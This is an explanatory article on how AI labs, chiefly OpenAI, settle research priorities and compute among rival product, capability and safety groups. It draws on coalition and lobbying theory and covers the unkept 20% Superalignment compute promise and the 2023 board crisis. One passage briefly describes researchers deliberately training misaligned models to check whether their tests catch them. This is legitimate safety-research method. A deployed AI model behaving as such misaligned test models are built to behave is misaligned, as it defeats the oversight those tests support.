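# How AI labs set research priorities and evaluation criteria across internal groups

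## How a firm made of rival groups settles what to work on

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies built around that work, while Google and Meta have labs inside a larger business. Researchers and managers at a lab propose more projects than it has the chips and staff to do, so someone has to choose among them. The choice matters outside the company because it determines how much effort goes into making models more powerful and how much into making them safe.

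Much of the competition is over compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which a lab divides among research, training new models and serving customers. Managers also divide staff, deciding, for example, whether an engineer speeds up a chatbot or builds tests for dangerous behaviour. Groups compete for places in training runs as well. Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for good results on tasks. Large runs are expensive and few, so a group that wants its data, new method or safety measure in the next model has to win a place before the run begins. Groups also compete over release dates, because more time for testing delays sales.

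Product groups build the services that customers pay for. Capability groups do capability research, which is meant to make models able to do more. Safety groups do safety research, which is meant to make models behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm when they do not. These categories are defined by the purpose of the work, and they overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to misbehave and also makes it a better product. A group that is short of compute therefore has some freedom in labelling its project, and a reason to choose whichever label is in favour that year.

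### Goals as the outcome of a bargain

Economists long had little to say about how rival groups within a firm reach a decision. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in their chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), edited by Alt and Shepsle, describe the standard model of a firm as a collection of possible production plans and a rule for picking one, such as "maximise profit". This model cannot represent a safety group and a product group that disagree about what the firm is for.

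Richard Cyert and James March, who worked together at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, started from the disagreement among a firm's rival groups. March published "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" in 1962, and he and Cyert published *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* in 1963. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, the introduction to a journal issue devoted to the book, ranks it among the most influential management books ever written. The MIT economist Robert Gibbons, a former student and open admirer of March, reconstructs the argument in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019).

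Its first premise is that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." On this view, "the lab wants to build safe AI" is shorthand for saying that some people in the lab want that, others want other things, and they have reached an agreement. Cyert and March thought conflict inside firms was too obvious for a realistic theory to assume it away. They therefore treated the firm as a coalition of groups, inside or around it, whose agreement is enough to make a decision. The groups around it include shareholders, suppliers and customers.

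People join a coalition for a return, which Cyert and March called a side payment. A group might receive money, staff, status, autonomy or a say over policy in exchange for its agreement. Many side payments are policy commitments, and these change what the firm is trying to do. If side payments were all cash, the firm could choose its goal first and then pay everyone to accept it. Suppose, for example, that a safety group agrees to a launch after executives promise not to sell any later model until the group has tested it. Keeping that promise is now one of the lab's goals. Gibbons gives the case of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisation studies at the expense of finance and accounting.

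Goals set this way may conflict. The dean, for example, may have promised something else to the finance professors the year before. Mie Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* stresses that Cyert and March saw the bargaining as continuous and did not expect it to produce consistent goals. Gibbons points out that contracts often cannot specify decisions inside an organisation, which is one reason people compensate each other with policy commitments. A group that has accepted such a commitment usually cannot enforce it in court.

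### Dividing 100 units of compute

Such bargains are fragile, as an invented example shows. A product group, a capability group and a safety group must divide 100 units of compute. Each wants as much as it can get, and any two can outvote the third. Product and capability first agree to take 50 units each, leaving safety with none. Safety then offers capability a new split, with 60 units for capability and 40 for safety. Both would gain, so they adopt it. Product is left with nothing, so it has a strong reason to make an offer of its own.

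| Split in force (product/capability/safety) | Split that defeats it | Groups in favour | Group against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50/0 | 0/60/40 | capability, safety | product |
| 0/60/40 | 50/0/50 | product, safety | capability |
| 50/0/50 | 60/40/0 | product, capability | safety |
| 60/40/0 | 0/50/50 | capability, safety | product |

The sequence never has to stop. In any split, at least one group holds some units, and the other two can both gain by agreeing to take those units and share them. Even from an equal split, two groups with 33 units each can move to 50 each at the expense of the third. In game theory terms, the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can overturn, is empty.

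If every proposed split can be outvoted by another, the result depends on the voting procedure. Suppose three groups are choosing between splits of 60/40/0, 0/60/40 and 40/0/60, and each group votes for whichever option gives it more. The second split beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. If an executive allows only two votes, the first between two of the splits and the second between the winner and the remaining split, the one held back for the second vote always wins. An executive who wants 60/40/0 can therefore get it, even though every group votes freely, by holding it back until 40/0/60 has defeated 0/60/40.

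Precedent can also stop the cycle. If the groups treat last quarter's split as the default and change it only when all three consent, any split that uses up the 100 units will hold, because every change takes units from at least one group. The default need not be fair or even sensible. It also helps that last quarter's split stands out as a solution, for a reason related to one Milgrom and Roberts give. Experimental subjects readily agree to split ten dollars equally, but they are more likely to posture and haggle when the thing to divide is more complicated and no solution stands out.

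Cyert and March argued that budgets and past practice stabilise the bargain between groups. A budget records it, so that groups do not reopen it each week. Augier describes how solutions that worked well for a firm become standard operating procedures, which managers reuse when a similar problem appears. The procedures change through search and learning, but people in the firm mostly work within them.

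The example simplifies by treating the 100 units as a fixed prize that the groups pass around, but Cyert and March insisted that side payments help determine what the prize is. A real safety group might give up 20 units in exchange for a promise about release dates, and that promise could affect how much the product group earns and so how many chips the lab can buy next year. Such trades make the bargaining more complex and make it harder to tell afterwards which groups gained most.

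### Living with the conflict

A bargain may hold for a while, but the groups still have different aims. Cyert and March call the way firms handle this the quasi-resolution of conflict. People live with inconsistent goals by dividing problems among departments and by attending to goals in turn. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in their tradition, covers both methods. When managers divide problems, each department handles a narrow set of questions and judges its answers by its own standard. A safety group that asks only whether a model is dangerous and a product group that asks only whether customers like it can work for months without quarreling, until one model has to satisfy both.

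Executives who attend to goals in turn work on whichever goal is furthest below target, then move to the next once the first is back on track. Several of the studies in the review found that managers reacted to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when results on a higher-priority goal were good. If revenue ranks above safety, such managers will leave a safety problem alone until sales are healthy.

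One study in *Content and process* points the other way. Gaba and Greve examined how airlines decided on changes to their fleets, where replacing an aircraft model with a poor safety record costs money. Airlines responded more strongly to safety shortfalls when profits were low. Gaba and Greve attribute this to managers under pressure prioritising threats to the firm's survival, since a crash can put an airline out of business. The finding applies to AI labs only to the extent that their executives believe a safety failure could do the same to the lab. Labs also have no evidence about an unreleased model as settled as the accident records airlines have for each type of aircraft. Obloj and Sengul, whose work the same review summarises, found a pattern less encouraging for safety groups. As firms pursued more goals at once, they became less likely to improve on market share, costs and exports,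 but their revenue and margin goals did not suffer.

Conflict between groups is easier to settle when a firm has organisational slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep every group in the coalition. If each of the three groups in the example would settle for 30 of the 100 units, 10 units are slack, and an executive can use them to fund a favourite project or quiet a complaint. If each group's minimum rises to 35, the claims come to 105 and somebody must go short. A lab that doubles its stock of chips is no better off if every group's minimum also doubles, because slack remains the same share of the total. Cyert and March did not think that managers built up slack on purpose, and many economists regard it as waste. *Content and process* adds that researchers still cannot say when managers will use slack to keep the peace and when they will use it for new ideas.

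### The price of lobbying

In most companies, rival groups not only bargain with one another but also try to persuade a superior who can overrule them. Economists call this influence activity. Milgrom and Roberts identify three kinds of loss from it. People spend time lobbying and slant the information they pass up. Executives make worse decisions because of what they have or haven't heard. And the rules firms adopt to limit lobbying create inefficiencies of their own.

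An executive cannot simply ignore the groups' lobbying. The people who know most about a project are usually the ones who want it funded, so an executive who stops listening to them also loses their information. Milgrom and Roberts compare this to the US Congress, which depends on the military for information about military needs and cannot separate real security concerns from rivalry between the services and personal ambition. At a lab, the capability group knows best how promising its method is, and the safety group knows best how worrying its test results are. Executives also have trouble sticking to their decisions. An executive may announce in January that allocations are final, but when a group arrives with a striking result in March, changing the allocation will look right. Groups keep preparing striking results because they expect this to happen.

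Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, gives the problem a mathematical form. Two managers disagree about what to do, and the best decision depends on facts that neither can observe. Both see a signal of those facts, and each can push the signal in a preferred direction. A push of size *x* costs the manager *x*²/2 in time taken from other work. Whoever has control of a decision knows that the other manager is pushing, and allows for it. In equilibrium each manager's push is

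*x* = *N* × *α* × *Δ* × *φ*

Here *N* is the number of decisions the manager does not control, *α* is how much the manager cares about them, and *Δ* is the distance between the two managers' preferred decisions. The last term, *φ*, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the decider gives to the signal relative to prior belief.

Take *α* = 1, *Δ* = 2 and *φ* = 0.5 for both managers. If each controls one of two decisions, each pushes by 1, and the total waste is ½ + ½ = 1. If one manager controls both, that manager has no reason to push, but the other pushes by 2, which wastes 2. Giving one manager both decisions therefore doubles the waste, even though nobody is deceived in Powell's model. A rise in *φ* also increases waste, because a group gains more from trying to influence a test result when the decider takes that result more seriously. A lab that adopts a new safety test or a new measure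 of research promise should expect the same effect.

In a 1988 essay, Milgrom and Roberts listed three ways firms can reduce lobbying: limit access to decision-makers, change the criteria to favour groups that do productive work, or pay people to spend their effort differently. They concluded that a well-designed organisation uses pay only as a last resort. Explicit criteria are an example of the second method. Managers write down tests for proposals before the decision and apply them to every group. A fixed share is stricter still, because nobody gains by arguing about the safety group's share if the group receives 25 units every quarter whatever happens.

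A fixed rule also prevents the lab from responding to events. If the safety group discovers an alarming behaviour in the spring, it still has 25 units, and if it doesn't hire enough researchers to use them, chips may stand idle while other groups wait. Powell concludes that rigid rules reduce influence activity but sometimes produce poor decisions. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that firms should restrict their executives' discretion above all over decisions that matter greatly to the staff but little to the organisation as a whole, such as who gets the corner office. Compute matters greatly to both, so a fixed rule for compute can do the lab more harm than one for office space, and the economic case for it is weaker.

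### Does a chief executive need a coalition?

This account may seem too elaborate for a company with a strong leader. A founder who controls the board can hear everyone out and then decide, and the groups will comply. Most economic models of organisations similarly assume that the boss chooses and, as Gibbons remarks, "then it just happens". Some field evidence also supports this view. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget* used Cyert and March's theory to study the managers who set the size and make-up of one data-processing department's staff, and found less bargaining than its hypotheses had predicted. The study covers only one department's staffing, where perhaps little was in dispute, but it is a reason not to assume that every budget results from bargaining within a coalition.

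A chief executive's orders work only if other people are willing to carry them out. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management, observed in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. People who object strongly enough can leave. Milgrom and Roberts describe what happened after Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Tenneco's executives had full legal power over the new subsidiary and intended to run it as an independent unit. Houston was used to paying its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the same pay standard needed to apply to everyone. Within a year, 34 percent of Houston's managers, 25 percent of its exploration staff and 19 percent of its production staff had left, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit.

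Milgrom and Roberts use the case to show a drawback of central authority, though it is only one acquisition in another industry. But a lab is at least as vulnerable to departures as an oil company, because much of what it knows is in its researchers' heads. Unlike a consultancy or a law firm, it also has chips, which it keeps when people resign. Investors have similar leverage to researchers. A lab that spends more than it earns must keep raising money, and investors can refuse or ask for changes first. A chief executive whose lab is funded by its parent company's profits faces less of this pressure.

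Both threats protect some groups more than others. Staff who could take a product or a training method to a competitor have more bargaining power than staff whose work the chief executive regards as optional. In the 100-unit example, the safety group did well because any two groups could make a decision, so the others needed its support as often as it needed theirs. If product and capability could decide between themselves, the safety group would receive only what one of them, the chief executive or someone outside the company insisted on.

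Any decision about what a lab works on raises three questions. The first is who decided, including the person with formal authority, the groups whose consent that person needed, and whoever settled which options came up and in what order. The second is whether a stated criterion changed the result. Executives can write a criterion to fit a choice they have already made, and groups can shape the evidence that goes into it, so the test is whether the lab would have chosen differently without it. The third is what safety work received when it competed with products. A promise of compute is a side payment that the recipients can rarely enforce, so the answer has to count the chips, people and time that the safety group actually got. Most people who can answer these questions took part in the bargaining and had something to gain from it, so any account that uses their testimony should also state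 their interest.

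## OpenAI: ranking research projects for compute

OpenAI's staff have divided roughly into capability, safety and product camps, which the journalist Karen Hao describes as the exploratory, safety and startup clans in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company. All three share one supply of chips. OpenAI's managers have explained in interviews how they divide the chips, and outside estimates of the company's spending can be used to check part of their account.

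### Who decides

In 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described how the company allocates compute. Senior leadership first splits it between research and the applied teams, which build products. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of research Mark Chen then divide the research share among projects. A small team moves chips between projects as work ends.

Senior leaders decide how much compute goes to products before Chen and Pachocki rank research projects, so the ranking only determines which research projects go without it. A research group that loses out can ask for chips that another research group holds, but it cannot get the product teams' chips unless a senior leader reopens the earlier decision.

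Chen described the ranking in a December 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. Chen wants the research organisation's roughly 500 people to learn the priorities both from what he tells them and from where the compute goes. Spending ten minutes on each project would take him and Pachocki 50 hours, so they presumably rely heavily on what the people requesting compute tell them. Chen agreed with his interviewer that researchers go to great lengths to get chips, and said they were "very creative in the ways that they try to make backroom deals".

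His stated criteria for the ranking are broad. He considers the core research roadmap and prefers work that might produce the next "paradigm", meaning a new way of building capable models, to work that repeats another lab's results or catches up with its test scores. Other projects can exist, but they rank lower. In a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen and Pachocki said the roadmap's main target was an automated researcher, a system that discovers new ideas in machine learning and other sciences.

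Two managers could accept all of this and still rank the same 300 projects differently. No written ranking criteria, scores or minimum standard for projects appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stated criterion has ever changed a project's rank.

Chen's favourite evidence for the method is reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. He told Core Memory that OpenAI bet on it more than two years earlier, when the bet was unpopular because the existing training methods were working well. He returned to the example in June 2026, in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), where he credited the conviction of Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, the previous chief scientist, and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. The case shows leaders funding a technique that many of their own staff doubted.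 But Chen picked it knowing how it turned out, and a fair test of the leaders' judgement would also include the unpopular bets that failed and the rejected projects that another lab later made work. He also had reason to want researchers to believe that his lab funds ambitious ideas, since he gave the December interview a few days after Google released a strong model, Gemini 3, and spent part of it on Meta's attempts to hire his staff.

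### A more directive system

By June 2026 Chen was describing a somewhat different method. He told Latent Space that OpenAI was focusing its bets and trying "a little bit more directive compute allocation". Leaders now tie perhaps three to five bets from each research organisation to the main roadmap and give them large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use for work they believe in or to adjust the leaders' allocations.

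Chen named three broad areas of research: pretraining, RL, and alignment together with post-training, the later work that shapes how a finished model behaves. If each area is one organisation, leaders choose about nine to fifteen large projects and managers decide much of the rest. Chen and Pachocki still run research jointly, but the managers below them now have more say over small projects and probably less over large ones.

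The pools resemble organisational slack given to middle managers. A manager can use them to keep a good researcher from leaving or to try an idea that would rank 250th on the spreadsheet. They also shift some lobbying from Chen to managers, since researchers with small projects now have more reason to approach a manager. How much this matters depends on the size of the pools, which Chen did not give.

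Chen said he and Pachocki also steer which evals (tests that score a model on a set of tasks) OpenAI builds, because each capability they want needs a test to show whether a model has it. The two therefore set the research goals, shape the measures of progress and distribute the compute.

Chen knows that teams can exploit such measures. A team can raise a model's score by training it on examples very close to those in a test, without making it better at anything else. OpenAI staff call this "benchmaxing", and Powell's model of lobbying predicts it. Chen's remedy is to separate the staff who write evals from the staff who optimise models, so that the eval writers gain by making the tests hard. He presented this as a philosophy and did not say how strictly OpenAI follows it.

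Good tests are also scarce. Chen spoke of an "evals crisis" because models now score near the maximum on the best-known tests. In the earlier a16z interview, he and Pachocki said that going from 96 to 98 percent on an old test was not very important, and that they wanted to measure real discoveries instead. Discoveries are harder to count than correct answers, so ranking projects by them depends more on the rankers' judgement.

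### What groups are competing for

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has estimated how OpenAI spent its compute in 2024. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes research $2 billion, and added this to training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The total is about $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

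The total is sensitive to that assumption. A three-year spread would raise R&D to $6 billion. The documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But Epoch checked the total against OpenAI's revenue and reported losses and found it plausible.

Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, those that directly produced released models. For the largest, GPT-4.5, Epoch estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and a rate of $2, the run would have cost about $350 million. The other models released around that time bring the total to roughly $500 million, a tenth of R&D spending.

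To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Both companies had disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
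| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The margins of error are wide. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute, and estimates of its cost range from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure spending, which overstates experiments' share of the computation because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run. Even so, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D spending at all three companies.

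At OpenAI, that left about $4.5 billion in 2024 for everything else: experiments at different scales, artificial training data, basic research and models the company never released. Research groups compete mostly over this money. It can be divided among many projects, unlike the spending on a final run, which is a single large job. An executive can give one project a thousand chips for a week and another none, then reverse the decision a month later.

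The results of these experiments also determine what goes into the final run. A group that wants its method in the next model has to show that the method works, and often that it still works at a larger scale, which takes chips. Chen told Latent Space that a researcher with hard evidence can change the roadmap, and that several core parts of it began this way. But a project ranked near the bottom of the list gets few chips, so it runs small experiments and has little evidence to show when Chen and Pachocki next open the spreadsheet.

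### The dispute of February 2026

Two months after Chen's podcast appearance, Criddle (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Ten current and former employees gave her that account. One person who knew the company's research plans said that blue-sky work had become hard to do, and that for people outside the central teams "it becomes increasingly political".

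According to Criddle, OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company told her that, in recent months, researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to find out whether an idea worked. Getting too few may be worse for the researcher than a refusal, since the project stays open and comes to the next review without a result. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives saw their work as less relevant to ChatGPT. A former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research but made it very difficult to direct resources to them.

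The most senior researcher in the story was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led the work on reasoning. He left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI. He was interested in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it learned before. People close to him said leaders had turned down his requests for compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

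Pachocki may well have been right. Brockman later took a similar view of model memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), he called it a detail whether a model's memory sits in its internal parameters, and said that letting models write notes to themselves had gone "unreasonably far". A chief scientist who turns down a proposal because he expects it to fail is doing his job. But without a published criterion, outsiders can't tell whether the judgement was scientific or political, and insiders may disagree about which it was. It is also awkward for Chen that the man who led his best example of an unpopular bet left because he could not get support for another.

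Chen rejected the Financial Times's account, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. People who have left a company, or lost an internal contest for chips, tend to think the contest was unfair, and Chen was defending decisions he had helped make.

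Epoch's figures can be used to check part of what he has said. He claimed in December that exploration takes more compute than training the model that OpenAI releases, and the 2024 estimate supports this. Some of the $4.5 billion spent outside final runs went to other things, such as artificial data, but even if only a quarter went to exploration, that would be more than twice the cost of the final runs.

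The February claim is stronger, and whether it is true depends on what "our compute" covers. In 2024, R&D and inference together came to $6.8 billion. More than half of that would be over $3.4 billion, or three-quarters of what OpenAI spent on R&D outside final runs. Foundational research could have taken that much, but this would have left little for work tied to particular products. Epoch estimates that R&D and inference were about equal by 2025. If so, all R&D came to only about half of the total, and that half included the final runs, so foundational research is unlikely to have been a majority. If Chen meant a majority of research compute, excluding the chips that serve customers, he could easily be right.

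The two accounts also use different categories. Chen talked about "foundational" research and the insiders about research outside language models, and these only partly overlap. A project on how language models reason over long periods may be both foundational and central to ChatGPT's future. OpenAI could therefore spend most of its research compute on foundational questions while turning down most requests from people who work on something other than language models, in which case both accounts would be true. Chen's count of hundreds of projects doesn't resolve this, because it omits how much compute each project received.

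No public data shows whether resources moved away from experimental work over time, which was the insiders' main complaint. Checking this would require at least two years of spending data broken down by type of project, and Epoch could not separate research from training for even one year. It is even harder to establish whether the process had become political. The best evidence would be a record of how much each group asked for, how much it got and why. OpenAI presumably has much of this in Chen's spreadsheet.

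Chen gave his December interview as commercial pressure on OpenAI was rising. He warned Core Memory's listeners against focusing too much on profit and argued that the best research would make it easy to earn money. That same month, the chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests. It isn't clear how much research compute was shifted because of the code red, if any, but the declaration shows that the roadmap was not the only thing setting priorities that winter.

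### Too few chips, and the end of Sora

Competition for compute among OpenAI's research projects grew harder in 2026 because demand rose faster than OpenAI could buy compute. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman predicted at a conference in June that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. He estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 million people used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while about a billion used ChatGPT. If most ChatGPT users also used agents, far more chips would be needed.

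That spring, Brockman had explained on the Big Technology podcast, which Versolexis transcribed, that OpenAI can't quickly buy more chips because it has to commit to them 18 to 24 months before delivery, and sometimes earlier. The supply in any given quarter is therefore close to fixed, and a group can gain chips only if another group gives them up. He said that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute "goes up, not down, over time".

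He has a reason to stress the shortage, because it justifies the enormous sums OpenAI raises for data centres. His claim is more credible because OpenAI also gave up something it valued. By the time of the spring interview, it was shutting down Sora, its video generation product.

Brockman told the podcast that OpenAI had ranked its possible applications, with a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems at the top, and did not have enough compute even for those two. He also gave a technical reason, that OpenAI found it hard to pursue both its GPT models and the Sora models, which it had built in a very different way, on what he called another "branch of the tech tree". The Sora research would continue, but for robotics. In September he gave Stratechery a more commercial explanation, saying OpenAI was too short of compute to prioritise the entertainment side of the consumer market.

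OpenAI kept image generation, although it too is partly a consumer entertainment product. Brockman said this was because image generation in ChatGPT runs on the GPT design, so work on the main models also improves it. Whether a project shares its technology with the GPT models is the closest thing in the public record to a criterion that changed a result. But Brockman also said that image generation was very popular in ChatGPT, and popularity alone might have saved it. He was explaining a decision that OpenAI had already made, and no public document shows that anyone had written down the criterion beforehand.

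The criterion would make sense politically as well as technically. Research on the GPT models gives the capability groups better results and the product groups a better ChatGPT, so both have a reason to support it. The Sora video team, which worked on a separate design, had less to offer either group. Its members had complained of too little compute before Brockman explained the shutdown, which suggests that Sora was losing out to other projects for chips well before OpenAI cancelled it.

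Brockman also said on the podcast that OpenAI used to treat research and deployment almost as separate things and now wanted to integrate them. In Cyert and March's account, separation between departments keeps conflicting goals apart, and integration gives up some of that separation. A lab that merges research and deployment may build more useful products, but research that does not help a product loses some of its protection.

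Safety research faces the same pressure, but the public figures show very little about how it has fared. Epoch's R&D total does not separate it out. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute" behind Astra, the model OpenAI released that month, went into safety and alignment, but he gave no number. Even a figure for Chen's alignment and post-training area would not isolate safety work, because post-training also makes models more useful to customers. Criddle reported that Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, moved to Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. They did not say whether she had been short of compute, staff or authority. The accounts of the ranking do not show what share of compute safety work received, either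 after OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to superintelligence safety in 2023 or when it shifted compute towards safety in 2026.

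## OpenAI: the promise of 20% of compute for superintelligence safety

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would work on how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wanted to solve this problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

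Existing methods of training models to behave well relied on people judging their answers, and Sutskever and Leike argued that people could not reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To check their methods, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment. The plan required some compute for experiments immediately and much more later if the automated researcher worked.

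Sutskever and Leike were less clear about who would receive the compute. They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike said the 20 percent was for "this effort", then rephrased it as the effort to align superintelligence. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Leike a few weeks after the announcement, said the compute would go to a project Leike would oversee.

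### How much compute was a fifth?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed stock of AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 stock is about 20,600. OpenAI had promised a share only of the compute it had already secured, so that number stayed fixed as the company grew. It equaled 5.3 percent of the 2024 stock and 1.2 percent of the 2025 stock.

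This calculation uses the stock at the end of 2023 as an estimate of the compute "secured to date" in July. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July, which would make the promise smaller. But "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and Brockman has said the company commits to chips 18 to 24 months ahead. If OpenAI had already ordered everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000, or between 4 and 5 percent of the 2025 stock.

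At $2 per chip per hour, 20,600 H100s cost about $360 million a year. That would have been a lot to spend on one research problem, but it is close to the estimated cost of the final training run for a single model, GPT-4.5, and about 7 percent of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

The amount of compute owed also depended on the schedule, which OpenAI never set. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The person listed several possible readings, which the table applies to Epoch's estimate for 2023. The 17 percent for the last year of the third reading is an assumption, because the source said only that "the bulk" might come at the end. A chip-year is one H100-equivalent running for a year.

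| Reading of the promise | Chips in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20,600 | 82,400 chip-years |
| 5% in each of four years | 5,150 | 20,600 chip-years |
| 1% in each of three years, then 17% | 1,030 | 20,600 chip-years |

Under the first reading, the team should have had 20 times as much compute in its first year as under the third. Under the third, OpenAI could have supplied 1 percent a year until July 2026 and still been on schedule.

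### A side payment without enforcement

The promise was what Cyert and March call a side payment, in this case a policy commitment that gave safety researchers a reason to join or stay at a company that was also racing to make models more capable. Sutskever and Leike ended the announcement with an appeal for applicants, and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported. In return, OpenAI could expect recruits and a better reputation for safety.

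The promise had no schedule, and nobody responsible for keeping it controlled the budget. Sutskever and Leike signed the announcement, but other executives decided whether to grant requests for chips. OpenAI did not commit to publishing how much compute the work received or to letting an outsider check, and it set no penalty for falling short. The main consequence of breaking the promise was embarrassment, and only if somebody disclosed the shortfall.

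OpenAI's exit agreements made disclosure less likely. According to Kahn, departing employees had to sign terms that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman later said he had not known about the provision and OpenAI had never enforced it. Even so, the people best placed to reveal a shortfall had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, equity or both.

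### Refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below a fifth. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new projects, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

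In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, as people might one day have to supervise superintelligence. One source said a lack of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources agreed that the team was short of compute but disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access worsened after the fight over Altman's job in November 2023. Another said that the problems had been there from the start, which would mean that the fight does not fully explain them.

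### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The board never fully explained its reasons. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company, lists among the board's reported concerns that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Sutskever had also compiled memos about Altman, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made public in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. They described the staff documents they obtained as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

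The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, its chief executive, but lacked the support of the people it needed to run the company afterwards. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and brought him back. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire them all. His offer made the threat credible because employees could leave together for a company with chips and money.

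Employees also had money at stake. Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that press reports said would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter does not show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many signed to protect their shares, and how many signed because they thought the company would collapse without him. The board could not withstand their combined pressure. Altman returned on November 22, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

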